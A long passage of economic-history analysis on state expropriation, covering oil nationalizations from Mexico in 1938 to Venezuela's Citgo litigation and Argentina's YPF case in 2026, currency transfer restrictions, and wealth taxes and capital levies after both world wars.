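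Mahdavi estimates the chance of nationalization in an average year at about 1 per cent. It rises to about 4 per cent when the oil price is three standard deviations above its mean, and to nearly 5 per cent when a country joins OPEC, the exporters' cartel. Mahdavi uses OPEC membership as a stand-in for the belief that foreigners are taking an unfair share, but concedes that the same traits may lead a country both to join and to nationalize. A move from full autocracy to full democracy lowers the predicted chance from 3 per cent to less than 1, though Mahdavi rates the evidence that domestic constraints matter as only "weak to modest".

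The model predicts periods better than countries. After oil prices jumped in 1973–74, Qatar's predicted chance of nationalizing rose from 35 to 62 per cent, and Guriev and colleagues list a taking there in 1974. But Mahdavi's estimate for Sudan peaks in the late 1970s, about two decades before Sudan nationalized in 1996. The model gives Uganda a 0.28 per cent chance in 2012, the year Uganda created a state oil company. Iran nationalized in 1951, when prices were low and its ruler faced more checks than most autocrats. Mahdavi attributes this to resentment that Britain got the larger share of the profits.

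### The restraints, and the evidence for each

The threat of losing future investment has the best-documented effect, at least on the behaviour of companies. In the model of Paltseva and colleagues, a government that breaks its agreement never sees another investment from that company. Let V be today's value of everything it expects to collect from the company in future, W the profit that the company is due to keep this year, and h the chance that a court would uphold the agreement. The government keeps its word if

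V ≥ (1 − h) × W.

If courts never intervene, a government will hold back only if the future is worth as much to it as everything it could take this year. If courts would stop half of all attempts, the future has to be worth only half that amount.

A company can raise V by postponing the benefits, so that the government always has more still to come. Paltseva and colleagues found this pattern in 2,620 oil and gas assets belonging to the seven largest multinationals. In countries with weak checks on the executive, investment, production and tax payments happened about two years later than in countries with strong ones. The delay costs the government about $80 million on an asset that pays just under $1 billion in tax. The companies also bear part of the cost, so they presumably believe that the threat of withdrawal has some effect.

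The delay disappears after a company has been in the country for about 20 years. An old relationship can then be the safest, because the government is finally receiving the large payments that the company put off. This differs from Vernon's account, in which an old investment is the most exposed because the company has already handed over what it had to offer.

Other investors may also withdraw after a seizure, and they have reason to. *Even constrained governments steal* (Graham, Johnston and Kingsley, 2015) cites research showing that a country that has expropriated once is significantly more likely to do it again. Withdrawal works as a punishment only if investors agree on what counts as a violation.

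Foreign retaliation used to include force. Paltseva and colleagues find that companies began to postpone investment and tax payments only around 1968 to 1973, which they link to the end of military protection. Military interventions by the United States, Britain and France had fallen from 2.5 a year to one a year in the mid-1960s, and in 1973 Arab exporters imposed an oil embargo on the United States without provoking a military response. If this interpretation is right, fear of an invasion or a coup had previously deterred governments from taking companies' property, as courts do elsewhere.

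Mahdavi's study offers indirect support. A country was more likely to nationalize in the year after others had done so, and the effect faded after about two years. Mahdavi argues that the first governments to act show the rest that retaliation is unlikely, but simple imitation would produce the same pattern.

The evidence that arbitration restrains governments is thinner. Graham, Johnston and Kingsley, in an article for Good Authority, a political science website, write that investment treaties have been quite successful in reducing expropriation. Outright expropriation has declined since the 1980s, while treaties spread. But oil prices also fell over much of that period, and governments had already taken many of the most tempting assets. Arbitration also usually makes a government pay for what it takes, without preventing the taking.

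A government may also hesitate because it can't run the asset without the owner's skills. In the model of Guriev and colleagues, a larger efficiency loss makes expropriation less likely, under mild assumptions about how prices vary. The data don't confirm this directly. Each extra percentage point of literacy was associated with about 10 per cent lower odds of nationalization, though countries with more educated people might be expected to nationalize more readily. But literacy is a poor guide to how many petroleum engineers a country has, and it was rising everywhere as the wave of takings ended. Guriev and colleagues add that skilled officials are also better at collecting taxes, which makes nationalization less necessary. Kobrin's contrast between manufacturing and extraction is better evidence that skills matter.

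A government that depends on private business for jobs and revenue should be less inclined to seize private wealth, particularly when money is short. Jensen, Johnston and colleagues argue in *Crisis and contract breach* (2019) that governments are less likely to expropriate investors during economic crises, contrary to the usual view. This fits the finding that oil takings cluster in boom years. The deterrent effect of jobs is harder to judge from oil, which employs few people for the money invested. Paltseva and colleagues cite investment of about $3.2 million per worker at American oil and gas companies, compared with $0.75 million at utilities, the next highest industry. Seizing a large employer would put far more livelihoods at risk.

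In most of these studies, courts and legislatures reduce outright expropriation. According to the Good Authority article, countries with more independent checks expropriate half as often as countries without them. Such checks may also help a government credibly promise to protect property. In a model by Guimaraes and Sheedy (2010), rulers can make that promise by sharing power with a larger group, but the group also wants a share of the proceeds of power, so taxes on capital end up inefficiently high.

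Christensen (2010), in *Democracy and Expropriations*, separates the effect of competition for votes from that of legal and political constraints, and finds that competition can raise the risk of expropriation for foreign investors. Foreign owners can't vote, and a promise to seize their property may be popular.

### Taking less visibly

Checks on a government also affect how it takes wealth. *Even constrained governments steal* compares expropriation with transfer restrictions, which let investors keep their property but stop them from changing local money into hard currency or sending it abroad. A government might freeze foreigners' bank accounts, tax currency exchange, or make companies exchange their dollars at an artificial rate.

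A government's expected political penalty for each method is ρ × c, where ρ is the chance that courts, legislators or others in the country notice and punish the breach, and c is the size of the penalty if they do. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and c is 100 for an expropriation, and 0.2 and 30 for a currency rule. The expected penalties are then 80 and 6. A reform that raises both by half adds 40 to the expected penalty for expropriation but only 3 to the one for the currency rule. Some governments will respond by switching from expropriation to currency rules, so stronger domestic checks could increase transfer restrictions.

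Expropriation makes headlines and frightens domestic companies, while currency restrictions are technical and mostly hurt foreigners. One investor told Graham and colleagues that transfer risk, the risk that a government stops investors from converting money or moving it abroad, "happens in banks, under the table on dark Saturday nights". The government can also call the restrictions temporary, and the International Monetary Fund accepts that short-term restrictions can be sound policy in a crisis.

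Taking property can bring a government large sums. In 2012 Argentina took 51 per cent of the oil company YPF, worth about $10.5 billion, from its Spanish owner. Graham and colleagues calculate that by January 2013 Argentina's currency rules were bringing in roughly $225 million a day, which would match the value of the YPF stake in about seven weeks. But the estimate is based on all trading at the official exchange rate, so some of the loss must have fallen on Argentines.

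Insurance records also suggest that transfer restrictions are common. Over 30 years from the 1970s, 200 of the 380 political risk claims reported by the Berne Union, an association of investment insurers, concerned currency transfer or conversion. *Even Constrained Governments Take* (Graham, Johnston and Kingsley, 2018), the published version of the study, concludes that checks on the executive reduce expropriation but have much less effect on transfer restrictions. Its test uses insurers' risk measures, which may partly reflect what insurers already believe about constrained governments.

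*Covert Confiscation* (2023), which covers expropriations in developing countries between 1960 and 2014, finds that more constrained regimes tend to use less direct methods. Itskhoki and Mukhin (2025) show in theory why a government that can't redistribute income through taxes might use currency restrictions to do it, even though they don't make the country as a whole better off. A wealthy owner in a country with strong courts is therefore safer from nationalization than from a change in the rules on moving money.

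### When to expect a taking

Seven conditions make a taking more likely. A government can take an asset without all of them being met, as Iran did in 1951. The evidence is strongest for a sudden rise in the asset's value and weakest for the government's ability to manage without the owner.

1. **Windfall:** the asset has suddenly become worth much more, so seizing it now brings in more than taxing it for years.
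2. **Failure of taxation:** the owner can avoid the taxes that would capture the gain, or the government objects to the owner's control and not only to the profit.
3. **Immobility:** the owner can't move the asset out of reach.
4. **Replaceable owner:** the state, or a buyer it chooses, can run the asset without the owner's skills.
5. **Little need for investors:** the government can do without further investment from the owner and from anyone else whom the seizure would frighten.
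6. **Weak retaliation:** foreign governments and tribunals are unlikely to respond, or the government can afford the response.
7. **Weak or avoidable checks:** courts and legislators can't stop the taking, or the government has a method that they are unlikely to notice or oppose.

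## Nationalizations of oil and other foreign-owned industry

### How many, where and when

Most statistics on expropriation go back to Kobrin, who counted 511 acts between 1960 and 1976, in which 76 developing countries took over 1,535 foreign-owned firms. Kobrin treated everything a government took from foreign investors in one industry in one year as a single act, so an act could cover one sawmill or every oil company in the country. Michael Minor extended the list through the 1980s, and Christopher Hajzler brought it up to 2006. *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"* (Çakır Melek 2014), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City working paper, combined these lists with an older one, for a total of 703 acts in 102 developing countries between 1922 and 2006.

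More than half of the 703 takings occurred from 1970 to 1976. Governments took very little in the 1980s and 1990s and more after 2000, as oil prices rose again. Manufacturing accounted for 24 per cent of the takings, petroleum for 18 per cent, infrastructure for 13 per cent, mining for 12 per cent, agriculture for 11 per cent, and banking and insurance for 10 per cent. African governments carried out 39 per cent of the takings and Latin American governments 30 per cent.

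Oil matters more than its share of nationalizations suggests. Çakır Melek reports that between 1970 and 1976 more than 35 countries took oil property that had produced over 70 per cent of the world's oil in 1970. In 2010 state companies still controlled more than three-quarters of the world's oil supplies.

The lists cover only foreign investors in developing countries, so they leave out Britain's nationalization of its coal mines in 1947 and every case in which a government took property from its own citizens. They also leave out taxes that took profits without changing ownership. Manzano and Monaldi (2008), in *The Political Economy of Oil Production in Latin America*, note that Britain raised its special tax on North Sea oil from 45 to 75 per cent when prices rose in the 1970s. The lists also omit governments that tried to take a company and gave up, or never dared to try. They therefore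 show that states have often been able to take foreign property, but not how often attempts succeed.

Political instability may not explain the wave of nationalizations in the 1970s. Minor, in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, repeated an earlier test of that explanation, came to doubt that the relationship exists, and suggested economic performance as a better explanation. Settled governments in Saudi Arabia and Venezuela carried out two of the decade's largest nationalizations in stages over several years.

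### Mexico, 1938

Foreign companies had produced oil in Mexico since the early 1900s. The 1917 constitution put their titles in doubt by declaring that underground oil belonged to the nation. Output peaked in 1921, and the companies then moved much of their new investment to Venezuela, so by the 1930s Mexico had less future investment to lose.

In 1937 Mexican oil workers went on strike. A labour board awarded them a large pay rise, the Supreme Court upheld the award on 1 March 1938, and the companies refused to pay. On 18 March President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them by decree, under a 1936 law that let the government spread compensation over ten years.

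The companies could do little inside Mexico, but they controlled most of the tankers and the foreign markets. They organized a boycott, and Mexico then sold oil to Germany and Italy. Output fell by about a fifth in 1938, but Mexican workers kept the fields and refineries running, and the country used much of what they produced.

The approach of war helped Mexico too, because the United States wanted a friendly neighbour more than it wanted full payment for its oil companies. In 1942 two experts, one appointed by each government, valued most of the American companies' property at about $24 million plus interest. The companies had also wanted payment for the oil still in the ground, which in Mexico's view they had never owned. The largest producer, the British-controlled company El Águila, settled in 1947 for about $81 million plus interest. Mexico finished paying it in 1962, 24 years after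 Cárdenas took over the industry.

### Iran, 1951

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, was a more valuable target. It operated under a 1901 concession, had found oil in 1908, and ran the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. The British government owned just over half of its shares. Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the industry in March 1951, and Mohammad Mosaddegh, who became prime minister a few weeks later, carried out the decision. The law allowed the government to set aside up to a quarter of its net oil revenue for the company's claims.

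Iran soon had hardly any revenue to set aside. The company withdrew its technicians and threatened to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil. In 1952 the British forced a tanker, the *Rose Mary*, into the port of Aden, where a colonial court ruled that its cargo belonged to the company. Iran's output fell by more than nine-tenths, and its neighbours pumped more to make up the shortfall. In July 1952 the International Court of Justice decided that it had no jurisdiction over Britain's complaint, but Iran's legal victory didn't bring back any customers.

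In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow Mosaddegh. A 1954 settlement partly reversed the nationalization. Iran kept formal ownership of the oil and the installations, while a consortium of Western companies ran them, sold the oil and shared the profits equally with the state. BP, which had once run the whole business, received 40 per cent of the consortium. Its new partners paid it for their shares, and Iran paid it £25 million. Iran didn't take over running the fields until 1973.

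The Iranian state held title to its oil for two decades without controlling it. The boycott had stopped Iran's oil income two years before the coup, which is the usual explanation for the failure of the 1951 nationalization. Mexico survived a similar boycott because it exported less of its oil and depended less on the income.

### Saudi Arabia and Venezuela

Saudi Arabia avoided Iran's difficulty by retaining the companies it was buying out. Aramco, the Arabian American Oil Company, operated under a 1933 concession. Its American owners were Exxon, Texaco and Chevron, with 30 per cent each, and Mobil, with 10 per cent. Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the oil minister, offered them a gradual sale, which he called "participation", instead of outright nationalization. The government acquired 25 per cent in 1973, raised its share to 60 per cent in 1974 and bought the rest by 1980. It based each payment on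 the book value of the equipment, which excluded the oil underground.

The four companies could hardly refuse, since Algeria, Libya and Iraq had all recently shown them what could happen if they did. But they went on managing the fields, and according to Çakır Melek foreigners still made up almost half of the workforce. Aramco didn't have a Saudi president until 1984. Saudi output rose by 167 per cent between 1970 and 1980.

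Venezuela also paid compensation and moved slowly, but it lost its foreign staff. A 1943 law gave the companies longer concessions in return for an income tax and an even split of the profits, and the industry then expanded for 15 years. In 1958 the government raised its share from 50 to 65 per cent by decree and announced that it would grant no more concessions. Capital spending in Venezuela's oil industry fell by more than 70 per cent between 1958 and 1961, while oil companies' capital spending elsewhere held steady.

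Venezuela's 1971 Reversion Law provided that wells, plant and equipment would pass to the state without payment when each concession expired, in most cases in 1983. Manzano and Monaldi calculate that the state's share of profits reached 94 per cent in 1974. At the end of 1975 the government cancelled the remaining concessions and took over the whole industry. The nationalization law limited compensation to the property's net book value. Estimates of what the companies received range from $1.0 billion to $1.3 billion.

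Extra revenue doesn't explain the last step to state ownership very well. A state that already receives 94 per cent of the profits gains at most another 6 per cent by owning the companies, and it ends up with less if total profits then fall by more than 6 per cent. The government also wanted control over investment and output, which a tax could not give it, and the companies had little reason to look after fields they were about to lose.

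### What nationalization cost the host countries

Çakır Melek measured the productivity lost to expropriation by comparing each country's barrels produced per oil worker with the U.S. figure. In the figures below, 100 represents a country's relative productivity in the year of its expropriation.

| Country (year of taking) | Average, five years before | Average, five years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
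| Algeria (1967) | 37.8 | 26.6 | −30% |
| Colombia (1974) | 194.4 | 77.5 | −60% |
| Peru (1985) | 158.5 | 74.5 | −53% |
| Venezuela (1975) | 130.9 | 86.4 | −34% |

The sample is only four countries, included because they had usable employment figures. Part of the fall in relative productivity came from a rise of about 30 per cent in American productivity between 1976 and 1985, which lowers every later figure in the comparison. In Colombia and Peru, relative productivity was already dropping before the takings. Still, it fell in all four countries, and Venezuela's decline was large even in absolute terms. In 1985 the country produced 45 per cent as much oil as in 1970, and 28 per cent as much per worker.

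OPEC's total output grew by 14 per cent in the 1970s, so a cut agreed by OPEC doesn't explain the fall in Venezuela's production. Çakır Melek attributes much of the fall to the loss of skilled foreigners. Foreigners made up 12 per cent of Venezuela's oil workers in 1957, about 2 per cent by the nationalization, and never more than 1 per cent afterwards. More than 70 per cent of them had at least a university degree, while Venezuelans of the same age had spent an average of 2.65 years in school. Venezuelans took over the senior jobs, and the state hired many more of them, increasing employment by about 10 per cent a year from 1975 to 1979, but production continued to fall.

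Algeria also replaced foreign staff with Algerians. Foreigners held 98 per cent of the posts for managers and engineers in 1962 and 28 per cent in 1971, while the number of Algerians in these posts rose from 9 to 970. Algerian output grew, but employment grew much faster.

The damage in Venezuela began long before the state took anything. Çakır Melek explains this with the example of a company that has 100 barrels in the ground and would normally extract 10 a year. If the company learns that it will lose the field in two years, it will pump more than 10 in each of those years and stop looking for new oil. From the early 1960s, Venezuela's companies extracted more each year than they added to the reserves. Productivity rose for a while, because a company that has stopped exploring needs fewer workers. The fear of nationalization may also have helped to cause it, since the government could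 see that the companies were extracting its oil faster than they replaced it, which gave it another reason to nationalize.

To separate these effects, Çakır Melek built a model of the industry in which foreign and Venezuelan workers are imperfect substitutes and the owners know in advance that nationalization is coming. The model reproduces about 80 per cent of the path of productivity between 1961 and 1980. In the model, nationalization reduces the industry's profits over that period by 65 per cent. The change in the workforce accounts for much of the fall in productivity. Hiring extra staff for political reasons also lowers productivity but reduces profits less. If the government had acted without warning, the immediate disruption would have been worse and the long-run losses smaller.

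That last result is hard to reconcile with the advance notice that some tribunals expect. It also comes from one calibrated model and one country. A government that only wanted to save oil for later would produce some of the same pattern, with growing reserves and falling output.

Investment in Venezuelan oil grew more than tenfold between 1975 and 1982, and spending on exploration more than sixteenfold, so a lack of investment does not explain the industry's decline after 1975. State ownership alone does not explain it either. Mexico's state oil company, created in 1938, more than quadrupled its output in the 1970s while its workforce only about doubled. By then Mexico had been training its own oil engineers for a generation. The contrast with Saudi Arabia also suggests that state ownership alone was not the cause, although Saudi oil is so cheap to produce that output might have soared under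 almost any management.

### Venezuela's second taking, and what the owners got back

By the 1990s Venezuela was inviting foreign companies back to develop the extra-heavy oil of the Orinoco belt, which needs processing in costly plants before a refinery can use it. Manzano and Monaldi see this as part of a cycle, also seen in Argentina, Bolivia and Ecuador, in which governments attract investment, wait for it to succeed, and then take a larger share when prices rise. Brazil, Colombia and Peru broke the pattern in the 2000s by strengthening the rights of private producers.

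In February 2007, about a decade after the investments, President Hugo Chávez decreed that the state oil company, PDVSA, must own at least 60 per cent of each Orinoco project. Chevron, Total, Statoil and BP accepted smaller stakes. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and Venezuela took over their shares within months.

ExxonMobil took its claim to two sets of arbitrators. The first awarded it $908 million against PDVSA in 2011, under the contract for its main project. The second, at the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, awarded it $1.6 billion against Venezuela in 2014, mostly for the same project. An ICSID committee annulled most of that award in 2017 because the tribunal had not properly considered a clause in which the company had agreed to limit its compensation. In 2023 a new tribunal valued the loss at about $985 million, subtracted the first award and awarded ExxonMobil the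 remaining $77 million.

ConocoPhillips was awarded far more, about $2 billion from PDVSA in 2018 and $8.7 billion from Venezuela at ICSID in 2019. An earlier ruling in the ICSID case had found that the government had not negotiated compensation in good faith. PDVSA paid roughly $750 million of the first award and then stopped. In January 2025, almost 18 years after the taking, a committee rejected Venezuela's attempt to annul the ICSID award.

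An owner who wins an award still has to collect it, and a state can usually protect the property it keeps at home. Venezuela's most valuable property abroad is Citgo, an American oil company with refineries in Louisiana, Texas and Illinois. In 2018 Leonard Stark, a federal judge in Delaware, ruled that Venezuela controlled its state oil company, PDVSA, so closely that Crystallex, a Canadian creditor of the state that had lost a gold project, could claim PDVSA's shares in Citgo's parent company. Other creditors followed, and BIC Magazine's *US judge approves bid from Elliott affiliate for Citgo* reports 15 creditors seeking nearly $19 billion. They include ConocoPhillips, the glassmaker O-I Glass and the mining company Rusoro, according to AllMind's *US judge authorizes sale of Citgo parent's shares to Elliott affiliate*.

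In November 2025 Stark approved the sale of Citgo to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott, for $5.9 billion, less than a third of what the creditors claim. The court's adviser had valued Citgo at about $13 billion, and Venezuela had valued it at more than $18 billion. A buyer at such an auction takes on years of appeals and needs a licence from the US Treasury, so a discount is natural, but it comes at the former owners' expense.

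### Since January 2026

The United States captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and took effective control of Venezuela's oil industry. Argus Media's *US Citgo sale hangs in the balance* (2026) described this as a new complication for the Citgo auction, and the sale has still not closed.

Venezuela still owns its oil, but it can't freely spend the revenue. Buyers pay into an account that the US Treasury manages, and Venezuelan officials apply for the money. Lee and Goodman (2026) report in *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* that sales brought in $12.26 billion up to the end of September and that the United States had released almost 99 per cent of it.

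None of this has given the companies that Venezuela expropriated access to its property. *General License No. 52C*, from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, lets established American firms do business with PDVSA if most payments to it go into accounts the Treasury chooses. The licence expressly does not allow anyone to enforce an arbitral award against PDVSA's property. In September the Treasury also blocked acting president Delcy Rodríguez's attempt to replace Citgo's board, as Mason (2026) reported in *Venezuela: US Blocks Delcy Rodríguez's Citgo Board Bid*.

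Opponents are still challenging the sale in court. Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale* reports that appeal judges sounded sceptical in October of the argument that an appearance of bias should undo the sale. At the end of November the mining company Gold Reserve, another creditor, asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and take new bids. Mann (2026) writes in *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* that the company cited Citgo's recovery and a bid of $12.13 billion, about twice Amber's price. Farnetano (2026) reports in *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026* that the Treasury is holding off a seizure of Citgo until 18 December.

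The list of unpaid awards against Venezuela keeps growing. In June a divided appeals court in Washington confirmed that the country owes more than $100 million to an oil investor from Barbados, as Law360 reported in *Split DC Circ. Backs Venezuela's $108M Arbitration Order*. American companies, which once depended on their government to send the navy, now depend on it for a licence, and the government has other plans for Venezuela's oil.

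### Argentina and YPF

Argentina paid one owner of the oil company YPF and still spent more than a decade in court with others. It took 51 per cent of YPF from the Spanish company Repsol in 2012, and Repsol accepted about $5 billion in Argentine bonds in 2014. Two former minority shareholders, Petersen and Eton Park, argued that Argentina should have offered to buy their shares as well, because YPF's bylaws required anyone who acquired control to make an offer to all shareholders. Argentina made no such offer. Burford Capital financed the claim in return for part of the proceeds.

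In 2023 Judge Loretta Preska in New York ordered Argentina to pay more than $16 billion in the YPF case. According to MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026), this was the largest judgment an American court had ever imposed on a state. An appeals court overturned it on 27 March 2026 by two votes to one. The majority held that Argentina's expropriation law rules out such claims, and that a company's bylaws are not a contract that could support the damages. The full court declined to rehear the case in June, and Preska formally vacated her judgment in October.

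Burford has asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December. The Court accepts only about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each term. Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise el* (2026) reports that Burford also brought a $14.4 billion claim at ICSID in September. The parties have yet to form a tribunal, and such cases usually take five to ten years.

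The reversal was based largely on Argentine law, which the American judges had to apply because the shareholders had bought into an Argentine company. A state can therefore use its own expropriation law to limit what it owes, even in a foreign court. International arbitrators give a government's own law less weight, and companies have won 86 per cent of the decided ICSID cases against Argentina, according to a count that Perfil cites. But a company that wins may still struggle to collect. ICSID arbitrators ruled against Argentina in 2017 in a case over the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas. American courts have since ordered Argentina to pay $390 million, and it is still resisting.

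### Which assets states could take and keep

These cases support the first premise of the reversibility reply, that states can take lawfully held wealth, specifically for assets that can't be moved, such as oilfields and refineries. Once a government had decided to take them, neither the owner's wealth nor a valid contract prevented it. Even in Iran, where foreign intelligence services helped remove the government, the company never regained title.

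The states, however, acquired less than the companies had owned. The companies' value also lay in engineers, tankers, customers and the ability to find more oil, and a decree could not transfer any of these. Mexico had enough workers of its own to keep the industry running, and Saudi Arabia paid the old owners to stay. Iran needed the company's customers and could not replace them. Venezuela got the wells but lost many of the people who knew how to get the most out of them. Some were gone years before the nationalization because the owners had seen it coming.

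Mexico took over foreign oil holdings in a day, Venezuela in four months in 2007, and Saudi Arabia over about seven years. Saudi Arabia's slow purchase did the least harm to production. Whether an owner was compensated depended less on the merits of its claim than on whether the state needed something from the owner's government or had assets that a foreign court could reach. Venezuela took ConocoPhillips's oil projects, for example, and may lose Citgo because that company is in the United States, within reach of American courts.

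## Taxes that take away wealth

A tax spares the government much of the trouble that follows a nationalization, because the tax office only has to value the property and collect the payment. Venezuela, for example, needed engineers to run the oilfields it had taken over. An annual wealth tax takes a small share of what a person owns every year, even if the property earns no income. A capital levy takes a share once, usually after a war or in a debt crisis. Leaving aside the legal limits on confiscatory rates, the effect of either tax depends mostly on how fast the fortune is growing.

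### The arithmetic of growth and tax

Suppose a fortune earns a return of r each year, and the government then takes a share t of the fortune and its return. The fortune grows by (1 + r)(1 − t) − 1 a year, which is roughly r − t when both are small. It shrinks only if t is greater than about r.

A 2 per cent wealth tax on a fortune that earns 5 per cent a year takes about two-fifths of the earnings and leaves the fortune growing at about 3 per cent. If the fortune earns 30 per cent, the same tax takes less than a tenth of the earnings, and the fortune still grows at 27 per cent. To stop that growth, the government would have to take about 23 per cent of the fortune every year.

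Most income taxes count a gain only when the owner sells. This weakens the advantage that an income tax has in principle for taxing fast-growing fortunes, which is that it takes the same share of a high return as of a low one. Fortune (2026) reports a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which found that California's billionaires paid $4.1 billion in income tax in a year, or about 0.2 per cent of their combined wealth of more than $2 trillion. If that wealth grew by 5 per cent, the tax took only 4 per cent of the gain.

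Even a wealth tax higher than the rate of return doesn't reduce a fortune to nothing if the owner keeps adding savings from work. If the owner adds s each year, the fortune settles at about s / (t − r), where t is the tax rate and r is the rate of return. Someone who saves $1 billion a year, earns a 5 per cent return and pays a 10 per cent wealth tax ends up with about $20 billion.

For a levy that takes a share L once, the number of years the owner needs to get back to the old level is

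n = ln[1 / (1 − L)] / ln(1 + r).

The rates in this table come from real levies and from one that California voters considered in 2026. The calculation assumes the owner pays the whole amount at once.

| Share taken | Years to recover at a 5% return | Years to recover at a 30% return |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (California's proposal, 2026) | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 20% (top French rate on wealth, 1945) | 4.6 | 0.9 |
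| 50% (West Germany, 1952) | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| 90% (top Japanese rate, 1946) | 47.2 | 8.8 |

A single levy therefore does little to limit the wealth of an owner with very high returns. Even if the government takes nine-tenths of the fortune, the owner regains it all in less than nine years.

The levy's one lasting effect is to keep the fortune at a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, provided the levy does not change the rate of return. But the owner's influence probably depends more on the fortune's share of all wealth. If everyone else's wealth grows at 5 per cent a year, an owner who earns 30 per cent recovers the old share in about 11 years.

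Returns of 30 per cent can't last indefinitely, though, because an owner who started with a thousandth of all wealth would own everything after about 32 years. A levy might also reduce the owner's return if it came from size, for example from dominating a market. The effect would be much smaller if the return came from skill, which a levy can't take away.

A government could repeat the 90 per cent levy every nine years. But the economic case for a capital levy depends on people believing that the government won't repeat it.

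### Why a levy should work once

O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, explains the attraction of taxing wealth only once. If the government bases the bill on what people owned on a date that has already passed, nobody can reduce it by moving money, spending it or emigrating. If people also believe that the levy will never recur, they have no reason to save or invest less afterwards. The government can then set a much higher rate than for an annual tax. Economists as different as Keynes and Hayek have supported the idea.

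The commitment problem arises here too, because people have to believe the promise, and a government that has just carried out one levy knows how to carry out another. Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, argues that a levy need not discourage saving even if the government can't guarantee that it will be the last. For this to hold, people must know in advance what kind of event would lead to a levy, be able to verify that the event has happened, and see that the government didn't control it. A major war may meet these conditions, but ordinary overspending doesn't. For this reason, O'Donovan doubts that taxpayers would have believed that the levy Donald Trump proposed in the late 1990s to pay off the American national debt would be a one-off.

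### The levies after the First World War

Eichengreen thinks that politics usually prevents a levy from working as it does in theory. Property owners resist it, and in a democracy their resistance causes delay. The delay gives them time to send money abroad, and the emergency that justified the levy recedes into the past.

Most European attempts to tax away wealth in the 1920s raised little. Germany passed a levy in December 1919 with rates from 10 to 65 per cent, but people could pay it over decades, and inflation over the next four years made the payments nearly worthless. Italy also spread its levy over many years. Eichengreen considers Italy's levy the closest to a success in that decade, but says it was really a tax on income from capital. Britain debated a levy for years and never imposed one.

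Czechoslovakia's levy did better. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, a study for the World Inequality Lab, notes that Eichengreen rated it "marginally successful". The new state acted quickly, controlled the movement of capital, and set the money aside for the costs of becoming independent, so people could believe that it wouldn't need to repeat the levy. The levy also fell on a small German minority. Brassac mentions two uglier levies aimed at people with little political protection, Turkey's on non-Muslims in 1942 and Nazi Germany's on Jews in 1938.

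Japan's levy of 1946 is the clearest success Eichengreen describes. Under American occupation, the government taxed household wealth above 100,000 yen, at rates that rose from 25 per cent to 90 per cent on wealth above 15 million yen. It had already blocked bank deposits and replaced the currency, which made money hard to hide. Only the richest 2 or 3 per cent of families had to pay, and few of them avoided it. The occupation suppressed much of the normal democratic process, so owners had little chance to delay the levy. Eichengreen adds that because a foreign power had imposed it, later Japanese governments didn't get a reputation for taking property.

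### The levies that the first accounts left out

Eichengreen's survey influenced policy for decades. In 2013, economists were discussing levies to pay down the debts left by the financial crisis. The International Monetary Fund relied on the survey to conclude that such levies had failed to reduce debt, mainly because delay had allowed avoidance and capital flight. O'Donovan objects that Eichengreen looked almost entirely at the years after the First World War and left out Europe's levies after the Second, many of which raised much more money and caused less hostility. Robson had covered these later levies in a 1959 survey and found their success "greater than anyone would reasonably have expected".

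West Germany imposed the largest of these taxes. The *Lastenausgleich*, or equalization of burdens, took 50 per cent of the assessed wealth of people who had kept their property through the war, and used the money to help refugees and people who had lost their homes. Parliament passed the main law in 1952 but based the bills on what people had owned at the currency reform of June 1948. Brassac estimates that the bills came to about 60 per cent of West Germany's national income in 1952, and finds that inflation eroded them much less than it did the French levy.

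Owners could pay the 50 per cent levy in instalments until 1979. Before interest, they owed one-sixtieth of the original fortune each year. A fortune that earned 5 per cent a year could cover this with a third of its first year's return and still grow. The levy therefore redistributed a great deal of money without necessarily breaking up the fortunes it taxed.

France's levy was smaller. In 1944 the national council of the Resistance promised to tax wartime gains, and in August 1945 the government introduced the *Impôt de solidarité nationale*, or national solidarity levy. Rates reached 20 per cent on wealth and 100 per cent on wartime gains. The valuation date was 4 June 1945, when the government began exchanging old banknotes for new ones. Officials valued property under the existing inheritance tax rules, so contemporaries called the process a "fiscal death".

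About 2.4 million households, 15 per cent of the total, filed returns. They declared wealth of 2,700 billion francs, which Brassac puts at 85 per cent of all private wealth in France. After deductions, they owed about 130 billion francs, less than 5 per cent of what they had declared but 12 per cent of national income. Because they paid mainly between 1946 and 1948, when prices were rising by about 50 per cent a year, their payments came to only about 3.2 per cent of national income. Brassac also finds that much of the wartime enrichment escaped tax.

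Brassac nevertheless calls the levy "fairly successful", partly because the government had never expected much revenue from it. That is a fair judgment of the administration, which managed to value most of the country's private wealth soon after a war. It is less convincing as evidence that a levy can reduce large fortunes, because Brassac's own sample of Parisian tax returns suggests that households experienced the levy as an extra income tax.

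Inflation probably took more from many French savers than the levy did. Three years of inflation at 50 per cent a year cut the real value of a bond that pays a fixed sum by about 70 per cent. Inflation doesn't require a vote in parliament, and Brassac points out that a government doesn't have to admit to having chosen it. But it spares owners of land and shares, so it is a poor way to take the kind of wealth the very rich usually hold.

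O'Donovan is right that older accounts of these levies were too pessimistic. West Germany was a democracy in 1952, and its legislators took four years to agree on a levy that still raised a great deal. The delay did little harm because the valuation date had already passed and capital controls kept money from leaving. Eichengreen's explanation of why levies fail is therefore more convincing than his conclusion that they almost always do. But the successful levies followed wars, currency reforms or occupations, and there are too few of them to separate the effects of each. O'Donovan acknowledges this shortage of cases and that the figures are often unreliable.

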